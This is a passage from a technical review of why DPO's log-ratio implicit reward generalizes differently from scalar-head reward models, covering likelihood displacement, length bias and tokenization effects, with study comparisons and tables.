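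Relabelling the tests would also not explain the results on familiar pairs. If held-out pairs from the training dataset are a mild wording shift, Lin and colleagues should have found a clear gap on them too.

The sharpest conflict is on RewardBench's reasoning section, which gives maths and code equal weight. The table compares Lin and colleagues' results for Gemma-2B with the average of Razin and colleagues' maths and code results after chat training:

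| Study and training data | Approximate training pairs | Scalar head | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 2,000 | 63.4 | 78.4 |
| Lin and colleagues, Arena | 22,000 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| Lin and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 83.0 | 71.7 |
| Lin and colleagues, HH-RLHF | 115,000 | 70.3 | 65.0 |

Both studies trained on UltraFeedback, but the log-ratio is 15.0 points more accurate than the scalar head in Razin and colleagues' experiment and 11.2 points less accurate in the other. Most of this difference comes from the scalar head, which is almost 20 points less accurate in Razin and colleagues' experiment than in the other study. The log-ratio is about 7 points more accurate.

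The log-ratio does better than the scalar head on the two smaller training sets and worse on the two larger ones. A scalar head may need many preference pairs before it is useful on unfamiliar subjects, because a few thousand chat pairs don't determine how it should score a program. If so, the log-ratio's advantage under domain shift could disappear with more data. Four rows aren't enough to establish this, since the datasets also differ in their prompts and labellers, and the two studies used different models.

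On familiar chat pairs, by contrast, Razin and colleagues' scalar heads averaged 75.2% on UltraFeedback, only 2.3 points below Lin and colleagues' Gemma-2B scalar head, despite having about a fiftieth of the training data. Their log-ratios averaged 64.6%, 10.2 points below Lin and colleagues' log-ratio. So the smaller dataset may have hurt the log-ratio more on chat and the scalar head more on maths and code. Neither study tested this by training on different amounts of the same data.

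The two teams also defined a fair comparison differently. Lin and colleagues tuned each reward separately and used at most two passes through the data, while Razin and colleagues used the same settings for both and checked that they fitted the training pairs equally well. Their five passes brought the average training loss on chat below 0.04, so both rewards had nearly memorized the 2,000 pairs. If memorizing the exact responses harms the log-ratio more, stopping earlier would have narrowed the gap.

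Razin and colleagues repeated the chat experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with higher and lower learning rates and values of β, and the overall pattern stayed the same. A bad choice of either is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but they don't report varying the number of training passes or choosing it separately for each reward.

Zhou and Li's 2026 comparison of the two Tulu 3 models is the closest later evidence. The scalar head did better at matching responses to a user's needs, which is closer to a test of style than of subject. But Zhou and Li evaluated released models and didn't vary the training data, so we can't use their result to choose between these explanations. A better test would train both rewards on 2,000, 20,000 and 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, tune the number of passes separately, and use the same paraphrases, code pairs and maths solutions each time. The correct and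 incorrect maths solutions should also match in length and style.

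## Does computing the reward from sequence likelihood cause the gap?

DPO computes its reward from the probabilities of responses, which add up to one, so training can't raise the reward of some responses without lowering the reward of others. A scalar head has no such constraint. The constraint could plausibly cause the ranking gap, because a training step on two responses also changes the rewards of responses that appear in no training pair.

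The constraint doesn't exclude any ranking, so it can't cause the gap by itself. But it affects which solution training reaches, and it helps explain why the probability of chosen responses often falls during DPO. Whether this fall makes rankings worse is less clear. Experiments that change parts of the reward suggest that the reference model, the intermediate tokens and the output over the vocabulary don't explain the gap on their own. The weakness seems to come from scoring a response by the probabilities of its own tokens, and a different training objective may reduce it.

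### Why some rewards must fall when others rise

Dividing the log-ratio reward by β and exponentiating it gives back the ratio of the two probabilities:

exp(r(x, y)/β) = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

Now multiply both sides by π_ref(y | x) and add up over every possible response to the prompt:

Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) = Σ π(y | x) = 1

The left-hand side is the average of exp(r/β) over responses sampled from the reference model, assuming that model gives every response nonzero probability. The average stays at one throughout training, so if some rewards rise, others have to fall.

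In the numerical example from the first section, the chosen response went from a probability of 0.02 to 0.03 and the rejected one from 0.10 to 0.08. All other responses together therefore went from 0.88 to 0.89. Their average value of exp(r/β) is now 0.89/0.88, or about 1.011, and the three parts still add up:

0.02 × 1.5 + 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.88 × 1.011 ≈ 1

This constraint is loose for long responses. A response of a few hundred tokens might have a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰. With β = 0.1, raising its reward by 3 multiplies that probability by e³⁰, to only e⁻¹⁷⁰, so the other responses lose almost no probability.

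The same derivation applies to the next token after any text. As in the example with "yes" and "certainly", the competition is much stronger there because a single word can easily have a probability of 0.4.

### Why the constraint excludes no ranking

By Rafailov and colleagues' theorem, any reward s(x, y), such as the output of a scalar head, has an equivalent log-ratio reward. One gets it by subtracting a number that depends only on the prompt:

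r(x, y) = s(x, y) − β log Σ π_ref(y′ | x) exp(s(x, y′)/β)

The subtraction divides every exp(s/β) by their average, so the new reward satisfies the sum-to-one identity without changing any ranking.

For example, suppose a prompt has four possible responses, each with a reference probability of 0.25, and β = 1. If a scalar head scores them 2, 1, 1 and 0, the number to subtract is about 1.24. The equivalent log-ratio rewards are 0.76, −0.24, −0.24 and −1.24. Two responses go from a positive reward to a negative one, but the order of the rewards and all the differences between them stay the same.

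The result isn't specific to language, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives it for image generators too.

A real network may be unable to produce the converted reward exactly because it has a limited number of parameters, but the sum-to-one identity would hold even with unlimited parameters. If the identity affects ranking, it must do so through how gradient descent changes the probabilities.

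### When chosen responses become less probable

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards. If training lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 5 and the rejected response's by 20, the loss falls just as much as if the chosen response had gained 15 and the rejected one had stayed the same. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this "likelihood underdetermination" and argues that it leads models to write responses unlike the examples in the training data.

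Likelihood displacement is a fall in the probability of chosen responses even as their margin over the rejected ones grows. Razin, Malladi and colleagues showed that the lost probability can go to responses with the opposite meaning, so training a model to refuse unsafe prompts can make it less likely to refuse them. They found that this tends to happen when the chosen and rejected responses are similar. They computed a similarity score for each training pair from the model's hidden representations, and removing the pairs with high scores prevented the failure.

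The sum-to-one constraint isn't enough to cause displacement. Suppose that both responses are one token long and the hidden representations are fixed. A small training step on the pair then changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to

1 − π(y⁺ | x) + π(y⁻ | x)

This is always positive, so the chosen response gains probability. Displacement therefore requires another cause, such as changes to the hidden representations or interference between positions or prompts.

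Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland described one source of interference, the squeezing effect, in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2025). It occurs when training lowers the probability of a token that was already unlikely. With fixed representations, a gradient step lowers that token's raw score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. The most likely token therefore gains the most. Here is one large step against a token D:

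| Token | Probability before | Change in raw score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | +0.60 | 68.3% |
| B | 30% | +0.30 | 25.3% |
| C | 9% | +0.09 | 6.2% |
| D | 1% | −0.99 | 0.2% |

Token D's probability was only 1%, but B and C together lost almost 8 percentage points, and A gained all of the lost probability. The step would have made B less likely even if people preferred that word.

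In DPO, these side effects cancel only while the two responses share the same preceding text. Once the responses diverge, the side effects can spread to the chosen response through similar hidden representations.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon and traces it to the part of the update that lowers the rejected response's likelihood. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, finds that the effect occurs when the rejected response is an "easy negative" that the model already considers unlikely. It attributes the effect to the lack of any control over the rejected response's part of the update, rather than to preference training itself. The analysis of squeezing also relied on an "unconstrained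 feature model", a simplified stand-in for a real network, as *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, reproduced displacement in a network small enough to track completely. The network assigned probabilities to ten responses for each of four prompts. Four of the ten were chosen responses, four were rejected, and two never appeared in the data. Each chosen or rejected response started with a probability of 0.12, which left about 0.02 for each unseen one. Over 500 passes of DPO, the probability of the chosen responses rose and then fell, while probability shifted to the two unseen responses.

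Yan and colleagues explain this by comparing how strongly the loss depends on the two probabilities:

(∂ℓ/∂π⁻) / (∂ℓ/∂π⁺) = −π⁺/π⁻

DPO pushes the log-ratio rewards of the chosen and rejected responses apart with equal force at every stage of training, whatever happens to their probabilities. The conclusion that DPO ends up merely suppressing rejected responses comes from differentiating the loss with respect to the probabilities themselves. As the rejected response becomes rare, the ratio of its derivative to the chosen response's derivative grows without limit. But the reward is a log-probability, and the derivative with respect to log π is π times the derivative with respect to π. Multiplying each derivative by its own probability makes the two exactly equal and opposite.

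### Does displacement make rankings worse?

These results are mainly about policies, and a policy can generate poor responses while its log-ratio still ranks responses well. For example, if the chosen response's log-ratio is −50 and the rejected one's is −80, the reward model ranks the pair correctly.

A scalar head can lower both rewards too. Under the formula that Razin and colleagues derived for fixed representations, a step on a pair changes the chosen response's own reward in proportion to

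⟨h(x, y⁺), h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)⟩

If the chosen response has the representation (1, 0) and the rejected one (2, 1), the scalar head's reward changes by −1 for the chosen response and by −3 for the rejected one. Yan and colleagues argue that scalar reward models don't suffer from the problems they found in DPO. That is true of lost probability, since a scalar head doesn't assign probabilities to responses, but the chosen response's reward can fall with a scalar head as well as with the log-ratio.

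With the log-ratio, however, when the rewards of both responses in a pair fall, another response's reward must rise, which can cause ranking errors. If this displacement moves probability from a refusal to a harmful answer, the refusal's log-ratio becomes negative and the harmful answer's becomes positive. The log-ratio would then rank this new pair incorrectly, with the harmful answer above the refusal, even if it ranked every training pair correctly.

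It's unclear how much such cases contribute to the gap on ordinary chat data. In a typical test pair, both responses are new, and if displacement raises both rewards equally, their order doesn't change. To find out, one could use the similarity score from Razin, Malladi and colleagues to identify the training pairs most likely to cause displacement, remove them, retrain both rewards on the rest, and see whether the gap on held-out pairs narrows.

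### Removing the reference model

The log-ratio uses a reference model, which a scalar head doesn't, and that model could be adding noise or error to the reward. Razin and colleagues tested this by replacing the log-ratio with the plain log-probability ln π(y | x) during training and testing. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their UltraFeedback training set and three random seeds. The new reward was still less accurate than a scalar head on reworded responses, and comparable or better on maths and code.

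Their theory predicts that removing the reference model should make little difference. The reference model is fixed, so it contributes nothing to the gradient of the reward, and the dependence on matching tokens stays the same. The starting point does change. With a reference model, every response starts with a reward of zero. Without one, the rewards start from the model's existing preferences, so two words that never appear in training would keep the order the model first gave them instead of being tied.

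The test removed the reference model but also changed the reward's scale. Razin and colleagues normally multiply the log-ratio by β = 0.01, but here they used the plain log-probability, which is equivalent to setting β to 1. The larger scale may have caused a separate problem, such as very large initial losses on pairs in which the rejected response started out far more probable. Still, the result agrees with Swamy and colleagues' experiment on summaries, where a gap also remained without the reference model.

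### Using every token's representation

Unlike the scalar head, the log-ratio uses the representations at earlier positions in the response. These don't capture the meaning of the whole response, so using them could make the reward less accurate.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a scalar head on the average representation of all the response's tokens, again with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback. It behaved much like the ordinary scalar head and was more accurate on reworded responses than either probability-based reward. So using incomplete representations doesn't by itself produce the weakness.

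This experiment also says something about adding up scores token by token. Applying a linear head to an average gives the same result as applying it to each token and averaging the scores:

u · (h₁ + … + h_T)/T = (u · h₁ + … + u · h_T)/T

This scalar head is therefore also a sum of per-token terms, except that it is divided by length. The important difference is that it scores every token with the same vector u, whereas the log-ratio uses a separate row of the unembedding matrix for each token in the vocabulary.

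One model and one training set aren't enough to answer the question. Razin and colleagues add that intermediate representations could still hurt the log-ratio in settings where the last token completely changes the meaning of a response. Averaging over positions also reduces the effect of misleading representations, because each position contributes only a small part of the score.

### Changing β and the learning rate

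With a smaller β, the model has to change its probabilities more to reach the same reward margin. In the main chat experiment, the average training loss fell below 0.04. A pair with that loss has a reward margin of about 3.2, which at β = 0.01 means that the log-probability gap between the two responses has moved by about 320. That is a very large change for responses of at most about 512 tokens. At β = 0.1, the same margin would need a change of only 32. If large probability shifts were making the log-ratio generalize badly, a larger β should help.

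But changing β or the learning rate didn't change the pattern in either the chat or the Persona experiments. In the Persona experiment, Razin and colleagues varied β from 0.005 to 0.1 and the learning rate from 5×10⁻⁷ to 5×10⁻⁶. Reaching the same margin with a β of 0.1 takes only a twentieth of the change in log-probability that it takes with a β of 0.005.

Lin and colleagues also found a gap after tuning β. β may affect the size of the gap, but these experiments give no evidence that a better value would remove it.

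### Asking the model for a verdict

The reward that uses the probability of "Yes" to judge a response ranked the Persona paraphrases perfectly, even though it also uses the unembedding matrix and a softmax over the whole vocabulary. Ordinary preference data are a harder test of whether the matrix or the softmax causes the weakness.

Razin and colleagues trained this reward on the same data, with the same six models and three seeds as in their main experiments. The average accuracies were:

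| Training data | Kind of shift | Log-ratio | Scalar head | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | None | 64.6 | 75.2 | 71.4 |
| Chat | Wording | 60.2 | 66.5 | 66.6 |
| Chat | Domain | 72.0 | 62.1 | 61.6 |
| Maths | None | 97.2 | 97.1 | 97.9 |
| Maths | Wording | 51.5 | 98.8 | 91.8 |
| Maths | Domain | 51.7 | 50.5 | 56.3 |

The Yes-probability reward closely resembles the scalar head, including in its failures. After training on chat, it scored 49.7% on RewardBench's maths pairs, about as low as the scalar head. It did slightly better than the scalar head on translation, at 66.0% in French and 67.2% in Spanish.

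The formula for a training step shows why the two should behave alike. Suppose for simplicity that the model gives all its probability to "Yes" and "No". Let p⁺, p⁻ and p′ be its probability of "Yes" for the chosen, rejected and unseen responses, and let h⁺, h⁻ and h′ be the representations from which it makes those predictions. With fixed representations, Razin and colleagues' formula then reduces to

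Δr(x′, y′) ≈ 2η p′(1 − p′) [ (1 − p⁺) ⟨h′, h⁺⟩ − p⁻ ⟨h′, h⁻⟩ ]

As with a scalar head, the unseen response's reward rises if its representation is similar to the chosen response's and falls if it is similar to the rejected response's. The words of the responses matter only through these representations. The softmax still makes two tokens compete, but they are always "Yes" and "No" rather than two ways of saying the same thing.

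The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the training loss differs. Instead of comparing two responses, it treats each one separately and minimizes

−ln π(Yes | x, y⁺) − ln π(No | x, y⁻)

The loss is unlikely to explain the result, though. The scalar head behaves differently from the log-ratio, which is trained with the same loss, and similarly to the Yes-probability reward, which is trained with a different one. Training the log-odds of "Yes" with the Bradley–Terry loss would be a cleaner test.

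### Removing the softmax

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* argues that DPO learns inefficiently because the vocabulary is large and most of its tokens are rare. It reports that removing the log-softmax from the log-ratio makes the reward more effective, and suggests that this change could improve PRIME, a reinforcement-learning method that relies on log-ratio rewards.

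Without the log-softmax, each token contributes only its raw score. Raw scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so the sum-to-one identity no longer applies. With fixed representations, the coefficient that compares two tokens in the step formula simplifies to 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, so training on one token can no longer push a different token in the opposite direction.

But the dependence on matching tokens remains. In the earlier one-token example, "certainly" and "nope" would each change by 0 instead of −0.2, so they would still be tied. Removing the softmax should therefore help with errors caused by competition between words, but not with the failure to learn anything about new words.

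The reported improvement suggests that normalization does some harm, but it doesn't show how much of the gap on reworded responses comes from it. Testing the modified reward on paraphrases and translations would help measure that. The change also removes the original reason for using DPO, which was that the reward corresponds to the probabilities from which the model generates text.

### Adding generative training to a scalar head

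Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) found in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* that adding generative training to a scalar-head model improved its rankings. This is evidence against the idea that learning to generate text harms a model's ability to judge it.

They were trying to solve a problem with scalar heads. A new head starts with random weights, so early training can distort the useful representations that the network already has. To prevent this, they kept the original language-model output next to the scalar head and trained both on the same hidden representations. The combined loss was

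(1 − α) × (Bradley–Terry loss of the scalar head) + α × (text-generation loss)

For the text-generation loss, they tried DPO, DPO without a reference model, and a loss that only raises the probability of the chosen response. They trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on 400,000 or 40,000 preference pairs from a collection called Unified-Feedback, and also tested the models on two unfamiliar datasets:

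| Pairs | Added loss | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | None | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | DPO | 73.8 | 79.2 | 73.4 |
| 400,000 | DPO without reference | 73.9 | 79.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Chosen responses only | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | None | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | DPO | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| 40,000 | DPO without reference | 71.4 | 76.6 | 72.1 |
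| 40,000 | Chosen responses only | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

All three losses improved accuracy on every test. With 400,000 training pairs, they added 1 to 2 points on familiar data and about 6 points on HHH-Alignment, which tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On RewardBench, the best version of a Mistral-7B model trained on 40,000 pairs scored 78.6, and an ordinary scalar head scored 68.2.

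In the DPO rows, which are the most relevant, the DPO loss trained the same hidden representations that the scalar head used, and the scalar head became more accurate. So the DPO loss doesn't necessarily damage those representations, at least when the scalar head's own loss is also training them. This makes it more likely that the log-ratio's weakness lies in how it turns the representations into a reward.

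Some of the benefit may have little to do with generating text, because general protection against overfitting also helps. An average of three ordinary scalar heads trained on the 400,000 pairs scored 76.8% on HHH-Alignment and 73.7% on MT-Bench. The gains also did not appear in every test. On RewardBench, a Gemma model with a linear head and reference-free DPO scored 61.7 after training on 40,000 pairs, below the ordinary scalar head's 64.5.

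Yang and colleagues' models could provide an unusually clean test of the gap, because one network has both kinds of output. If the scalar head and the log-ratio were each used to rank the same pairs, the representations would be the same and only the way of computing the reward would differ.

### Training the log-ratio on every prefix

A 2026 modification shows that the reward can do much better under a change of format while remaining a log-ratio. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* states that the log-ratio is not intrinsically unsuitable as a reward. It addresses a problem with ordinary training, which constrains only the total for a complete response, so the individual terms can reflect formatting or other superficial patterns.

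The proposed method trains the score of every prefix, meaning the response up to a given token. The score is the prefix's log-ratio divided by its number of tokens. Training pushes each prefix's score above a fixed margin if the complete solution is correct, and below the negative of that margin if it is wrong.

The researchers trained the reward models on solutions written by a fine-tuned model in a highly structured format. They then tested whether the rewards could be used to locate mistakes in ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in a different format. The table gives average F1 scores (higher is better). Q-RM is an explicit reward model, and "outcome labels" means the model was trained to classify whole responses as correct or incorrect instead of comparing pairs.

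| Starting model | Q-RM | Log-ratio, DPO | Log-ratio, outcome labels | Log-ratio, every prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 38.2 | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.3 | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.3 | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.7 | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 |

With DPO training, the log-ratio scored up to 10.4 points lower than the explicit model on three of the four starting models. When it was trained on every prefix instead, it scored slightly higher than the explicit model on those three and 6.7 points higher on the fourth.

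Switching from comparisons to outcome labels made little difference or lowered the score. The Yes-probability experiment also computed the loss on each response separately, but this probably isn't what made its reward robust, since it didn't help the log-ratio here.

The new method changes several things at once, including the division by length, the margin and the training on prefixes, so the table can't show which change matters most. Finding a mistake in a solution is also different from ranking two complete responses. When the researchers used the rewards to pick the best of several solutions in the familiar format, the new method beat the DPO version by only 0.1 to 1.8 points. The new method was better at choosing complete solutions when later prefixes had more weight, and better at finding mistakes when earlier ones did.

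## Do response length and tokenization cause the gap?

The log-ratio has one term per token, so a long response can get a larger reward than a short one without being better. Length clearly affects log-ratio rewards, especially on text the trained model wrote itself. But it probably isn't the main cause of the gap, because scalar heads also favour longer responses and the log-ratio can fail badly on responses of nearly equal length.

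Tokenization could matter too, since the log-ratio scores only one way of splitting a text into tokens. A rough calculation suggests this effect is usually small.

### How small differences add up

If a response has T tokens, its log-ratio reward is

r(x, y) = β × T × (average log-ratio per token)

Suppose the average log-ratio per token is 0.02, so training has made each token about 2% more probable. With β = 0.1, a 100-token response has a reward of 0.2 and a 300-token response has a reward of 0.6. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that difference into a 60% chance that the longer response is better, even though the average log-ratio per token is the same in both.

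If the average is −0.02, the rewards are −0.2 and −0.6, and the shorter response wins, as may have happened on RewardBench's maths pairs.

Whether an extra token raises or lowers the log-ratio reward depends partly on which model wrote the text. When the trained model picks the next token, the expected log-ratio is the KL divergence from the reference model's next-token distribution, which is never negative, so each extra token adds to the reward on average. When the reference model writes the text, the expected log-ratio is minus a KL divergence, so each extra token lowers the reward on average. The log-ratio reward can therefore be higher for long responses from the trained model and for short ones from the reference model, even if the preference labels had nothing to do with length.

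### Length matters most on the model's own text

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's conversations and on Reddit summaries. The chosen responses were only about 5% and 8% longer than the rejected ones, respectively, yet the DPO models wrote answers about twice as long on average.

Park and colleagues then measured how well length predicted the log-ratio reward. Length barely predicted the reward on responses from the preference datasets, but it explained 30% to 46% of the variance on the DPO models' own responses. They interpret this as a failure outside the training distribution. But the KL argument implies some correlation whenever a model scores its own text, so scoring unfamiliar responses from a third model would test their interpretation better.

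Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues repeated the measurement with Pythia models of three sizes in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Length explained more of the reward in smaller models and in models trained to stay closer to the reference model. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features. If so, length should contribute less to the gap in larger models, but Lin and colleagues' results don't clearly show whether the gap shrinks with model size.

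### Do length corrections improve ranking?

Researchers have proposed several corrections, mostly to stop chatbots from writing needlessly long answers. If a correction improves a model's writing, that is only weak evidence that the model also ranks responses better, because Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found no discernible relationship between the log-ratio's ranking accuracy and the quality of the generated summaries among DPO models of the same size.

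Park and colleagues add a term to the reward inside the training loss:

β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + αT

With a positive α, the added term accounts for some of the preference for longer responses, so the log-ratio only has to learn the rest. The corrected models' win rates were up to about 20% higher than those of ordinary DPO models that wrote equally long answers. These win rates measure generated text, however, and the log-ratio still depended heavily on length when it scored the corrected models' own responses.

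Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, give the clearest evidence that length can disrupt DPO training. They took 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which the chosen response was longer and 27,000 in which it was shorter, and trained a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model on each set. They also tested a correction called SamPO, which samples tokens at random from the longer response so that both sums have the same number of terms. The average scores on five benchmarks, including maths, general knowledge and instruction following, were:

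| Training pairs | Ordinary DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen response shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All of UltraFeedback | 52.0 | 52.8 |

Before preference training, the model scored 49.7. SamPO therefore prevented the damage from the second set of pairs but didn't improve on the starting model. Lu and colleagues believe that this dependence on length is unique to DPO, but they didn't train scalar heads on the same two sets. Their tests also measured the models' written responses, not their accuracy at ranking unfamiliar ones.

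*SimPO* (2024) does report higher ranking accuracy. Its reward is the average log-probability per token, with no reference model:

r(x, y) = (β/T) log π(y | x)

This reward ranked held-out UltraFeedback pairs more accurately than DPO's log-ratio. But the training pairs also came from UltraFeedback, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar data. The method also requires the chosen response's reward to exceed the rejected response's by a target margin, and raising that margin alone increased accuracy. The improvement may therefore have little to do with length.

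*SimPO* also points out that the reference model offsets some of the effect of length. A long response has a low total probability under both the trained model and the reference model, and much of this effect cancels in the ratio. On held-out responses, the correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 for a model trained on total log-probability without a reference, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. These figures describe the models' probabilities, so they are only indirect evidence about DPO's reward.

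One can also correct the log-ratio for length after training. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, had DPO models score 16 of their own responses to each prompt and used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as a new training pair. The higher-scoring response was on average 1,031 characters longer. When they subtracted a small penalty for each character from the score, it was on average 21 characters shorter.

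On AlpacaEval, which also evaluates generated text, a Zephyr-7B model trained only on the corrected pairs had a length-controlled win rate of 18.9%, compared with 13.3% without the penalty. Doubling the penalty lowered the win rate to 14.4%.

Most later methods have had the same aim. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports better performance with responses 10% to 40% shorter. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) combines average log-probability with a length-dependent margin, and reports win rates, response lengths and benchmark scores.

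None of these results shows that correcting for length makes the log-ratio rank unfamiliar responses more accurately. Researchers could run a first test on existing DPO models, without new training, by dividing each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response or subtracting a length penalty, then recomputing accuracy on unfamiliar pairs.

### Scalar heads favour long answers too

A scalar head doesn't add up token scores, but it can still learn to score longer responses higher, because the hidden representation can carry information about length. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an explicit reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence description of Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to a version with one wrong word, and 4.66 to a longer version with the same error.

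In their RM-Bench results, accuracy depends strongly on which response is longer or has more formatting:

| Model | Form of reward | Correct response more elaborate | Same style | Wrong response more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar head | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar head | 88.6 | 67.1 | 34.9 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | Log-ratio | 86.9 | 66.7 | 37.7 |
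| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | Log-ratio | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

RM-Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-DPO-13B have almost the same pattern despite their different rewards, so a strong preference for elaborate answers isn't specific to the log-ratio. SOLAR does better when the wrong response is more elaborate, so it seems to prefer plainer answers. We can't tell from the table how the form of the reward affects length bias, because these models differ in training data.

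Correcting length bias can create another bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against a scalar-head reward model, with an added length penalty. The responses became shorter, but the model expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. The last two changes did not occur without the penalty.

The paper also proves that no score on a fixed set of test pairs, including ranking accuracy, can reliably distinguish a correction that removed a bias from one that shifted the problem elsewhere. Making that distinction also requires examining the responses a policy produces when it optimizes the corrected reward. None of the 30 published corrections the paper surveys reported enough evidence to make it. A length-corrected log-ratio could therefore rank benchmark pairs better and still be a poor training signal.

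### Comparing the two rewards at equal length

No published experiment seems to train both rewards on the same data and compare them on unfamiliar pairs matched for length. RM-Bench comes closest. It tests every combination of styles, so a reward that simply favoured the more elaborate response would score about 50% overall. Correct and incorrect responses in the same style also have similar lengths in some subjects, such as maths, where concise responses average 319 tokens when correct and 321 when incorrect. But in chat, detailed responses average 351 tokens when correct and 406 when incorrect.

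On this benchmark, the log-ratio beat the scalar head in all four Tulu 2.5 comparisons on shared preference data. This would be expected if length differences had hurt the log-ratio's performance on other tests, but unmatched training settings, among other things, could also explain it. Scoring only the same-style pairs would separate the effect of length more cleanly.

RewardBench (Lambert et al.) includes 95 chat pairs that compare two models with similar average response lengths. But as with the rest of RewardBench, the public models' scores on these pairs can't isolate the effect of the reward's form.

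Chen, Liu and colleagues compared the two rewards on a DPO model's own responses. They trained both from the same version of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and used GPT-4o's preferences as the correct labels. The log-ratio agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs, and the scalar head on 62.4%. But the pairs came from their dataset, which paired the responses with the highest and lowest length-adjusted log-ratio scores. The two scores in each pair were therefore unusually far apart, which probably made it easier for the log-ratio to rank the responses correctly. Randomly chosen pairs matched for length would be a fairer test.

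The log-ratio can fail even when responses are similar in length. In Razin and colleagues' Persona experiment, all the replies were only a few words long, yet the log-ratio misranked almost every paraphrased pair. Length may still add to the problem on ordinary chat, where responses vary much more in length.

One could measure this by taking their scalar head that averages the representations of all tokens and replacing the average with a sum. The reward could then grow with length, as the log-ratio does. If this version ranked unfamiliar responses much less accurately than the original, length would be a likely cause of the gap.

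### One string, several splits

A token can be a whole word or part of one, so different token sequences can spell the same text. For example, "unhappy" might be a single token or "un" followed by "happy". The tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, normally uses one standard split, but the language model also gives some probability to the others. DPO's log-ratio uses only the probability of the standard split, although the text's probability is the sum over all the splits.

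Suppose that training doubles the probability of the single token and leaves the other split unchanged. With β = 0.1, the rewards are:

| Split | Reference probability | Trained probability | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "unhappy" | 0.0100 | 0.0200 | 0.069 |
| "un" + "happy" | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Both together | 0.0102 | 0.0202 | 0.068 |

DPO's log-ratio reward for the same word can be 0.069 or zero, depending on how the word is split into tokens. But the standard split has nearly all of the text's probability, so its reward is almost the same as the reward computed from the total probability of all splits.

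More generally, let s be the share of a text's probability that belongs to its standard split. Then

reward of the standard split = reward of the text + β log(s_trained / s_ref)

Ignoring the other splits therefore changes the reward only if training changes this share. Suppose a response has 300 words, and training lowers the share for each word from 99.9% to 99.8%. If we treat the words as independent, the share for the whole response falls by about 26%, which lowers the reward by only 0.03 when β = 0.1.

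The effect could be larger for rejected responses in the training data. DPO directly lowers the probability of their standard splits, and the alternative splits may not fall as far. Scoring a rejected response with a different split might then restore much of its lost reward.

### Different splits and different words

Ordinary ranking tests provide little evidence about whether the log-ratio is sensitive to how a fixed text is split into tokens, because the same tokenizer normally processes the training and test responses. The paraphrases and translations in Razin and colleagues' experiments change the words themselves, so the log-ratio's errors on them are evidence of sensitivity to word choice rather than to tokenization.

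A small change in spelling, such as a typing error, can split a familiar word into several tokens while leaving its meaning clear. But it also changes the text, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the split either.

Scalar heads could also be sensitive to how text is split into tokens, since an unusual split changes the hidden representation. A direct test would keep each response's text fixed, replace its standard split with random alternatives, and count how often the ranking under each reward changes. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Razin and colleagues varied the split this way, so their experiments provide no evidence that tokenization itself causes the gap.

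## Do limited preference pairs hurt the log-ratio reward more than the scalar head?

In a matched comparison, both rewards are trained on the same preference pairs. If those pairs cover too narrow a range of responses, both rewards should be less accurate on unfamiliar ones. Limited data can therefore explain the gap in generalization only if it hurts the log-ratio reward more than the scalar head.

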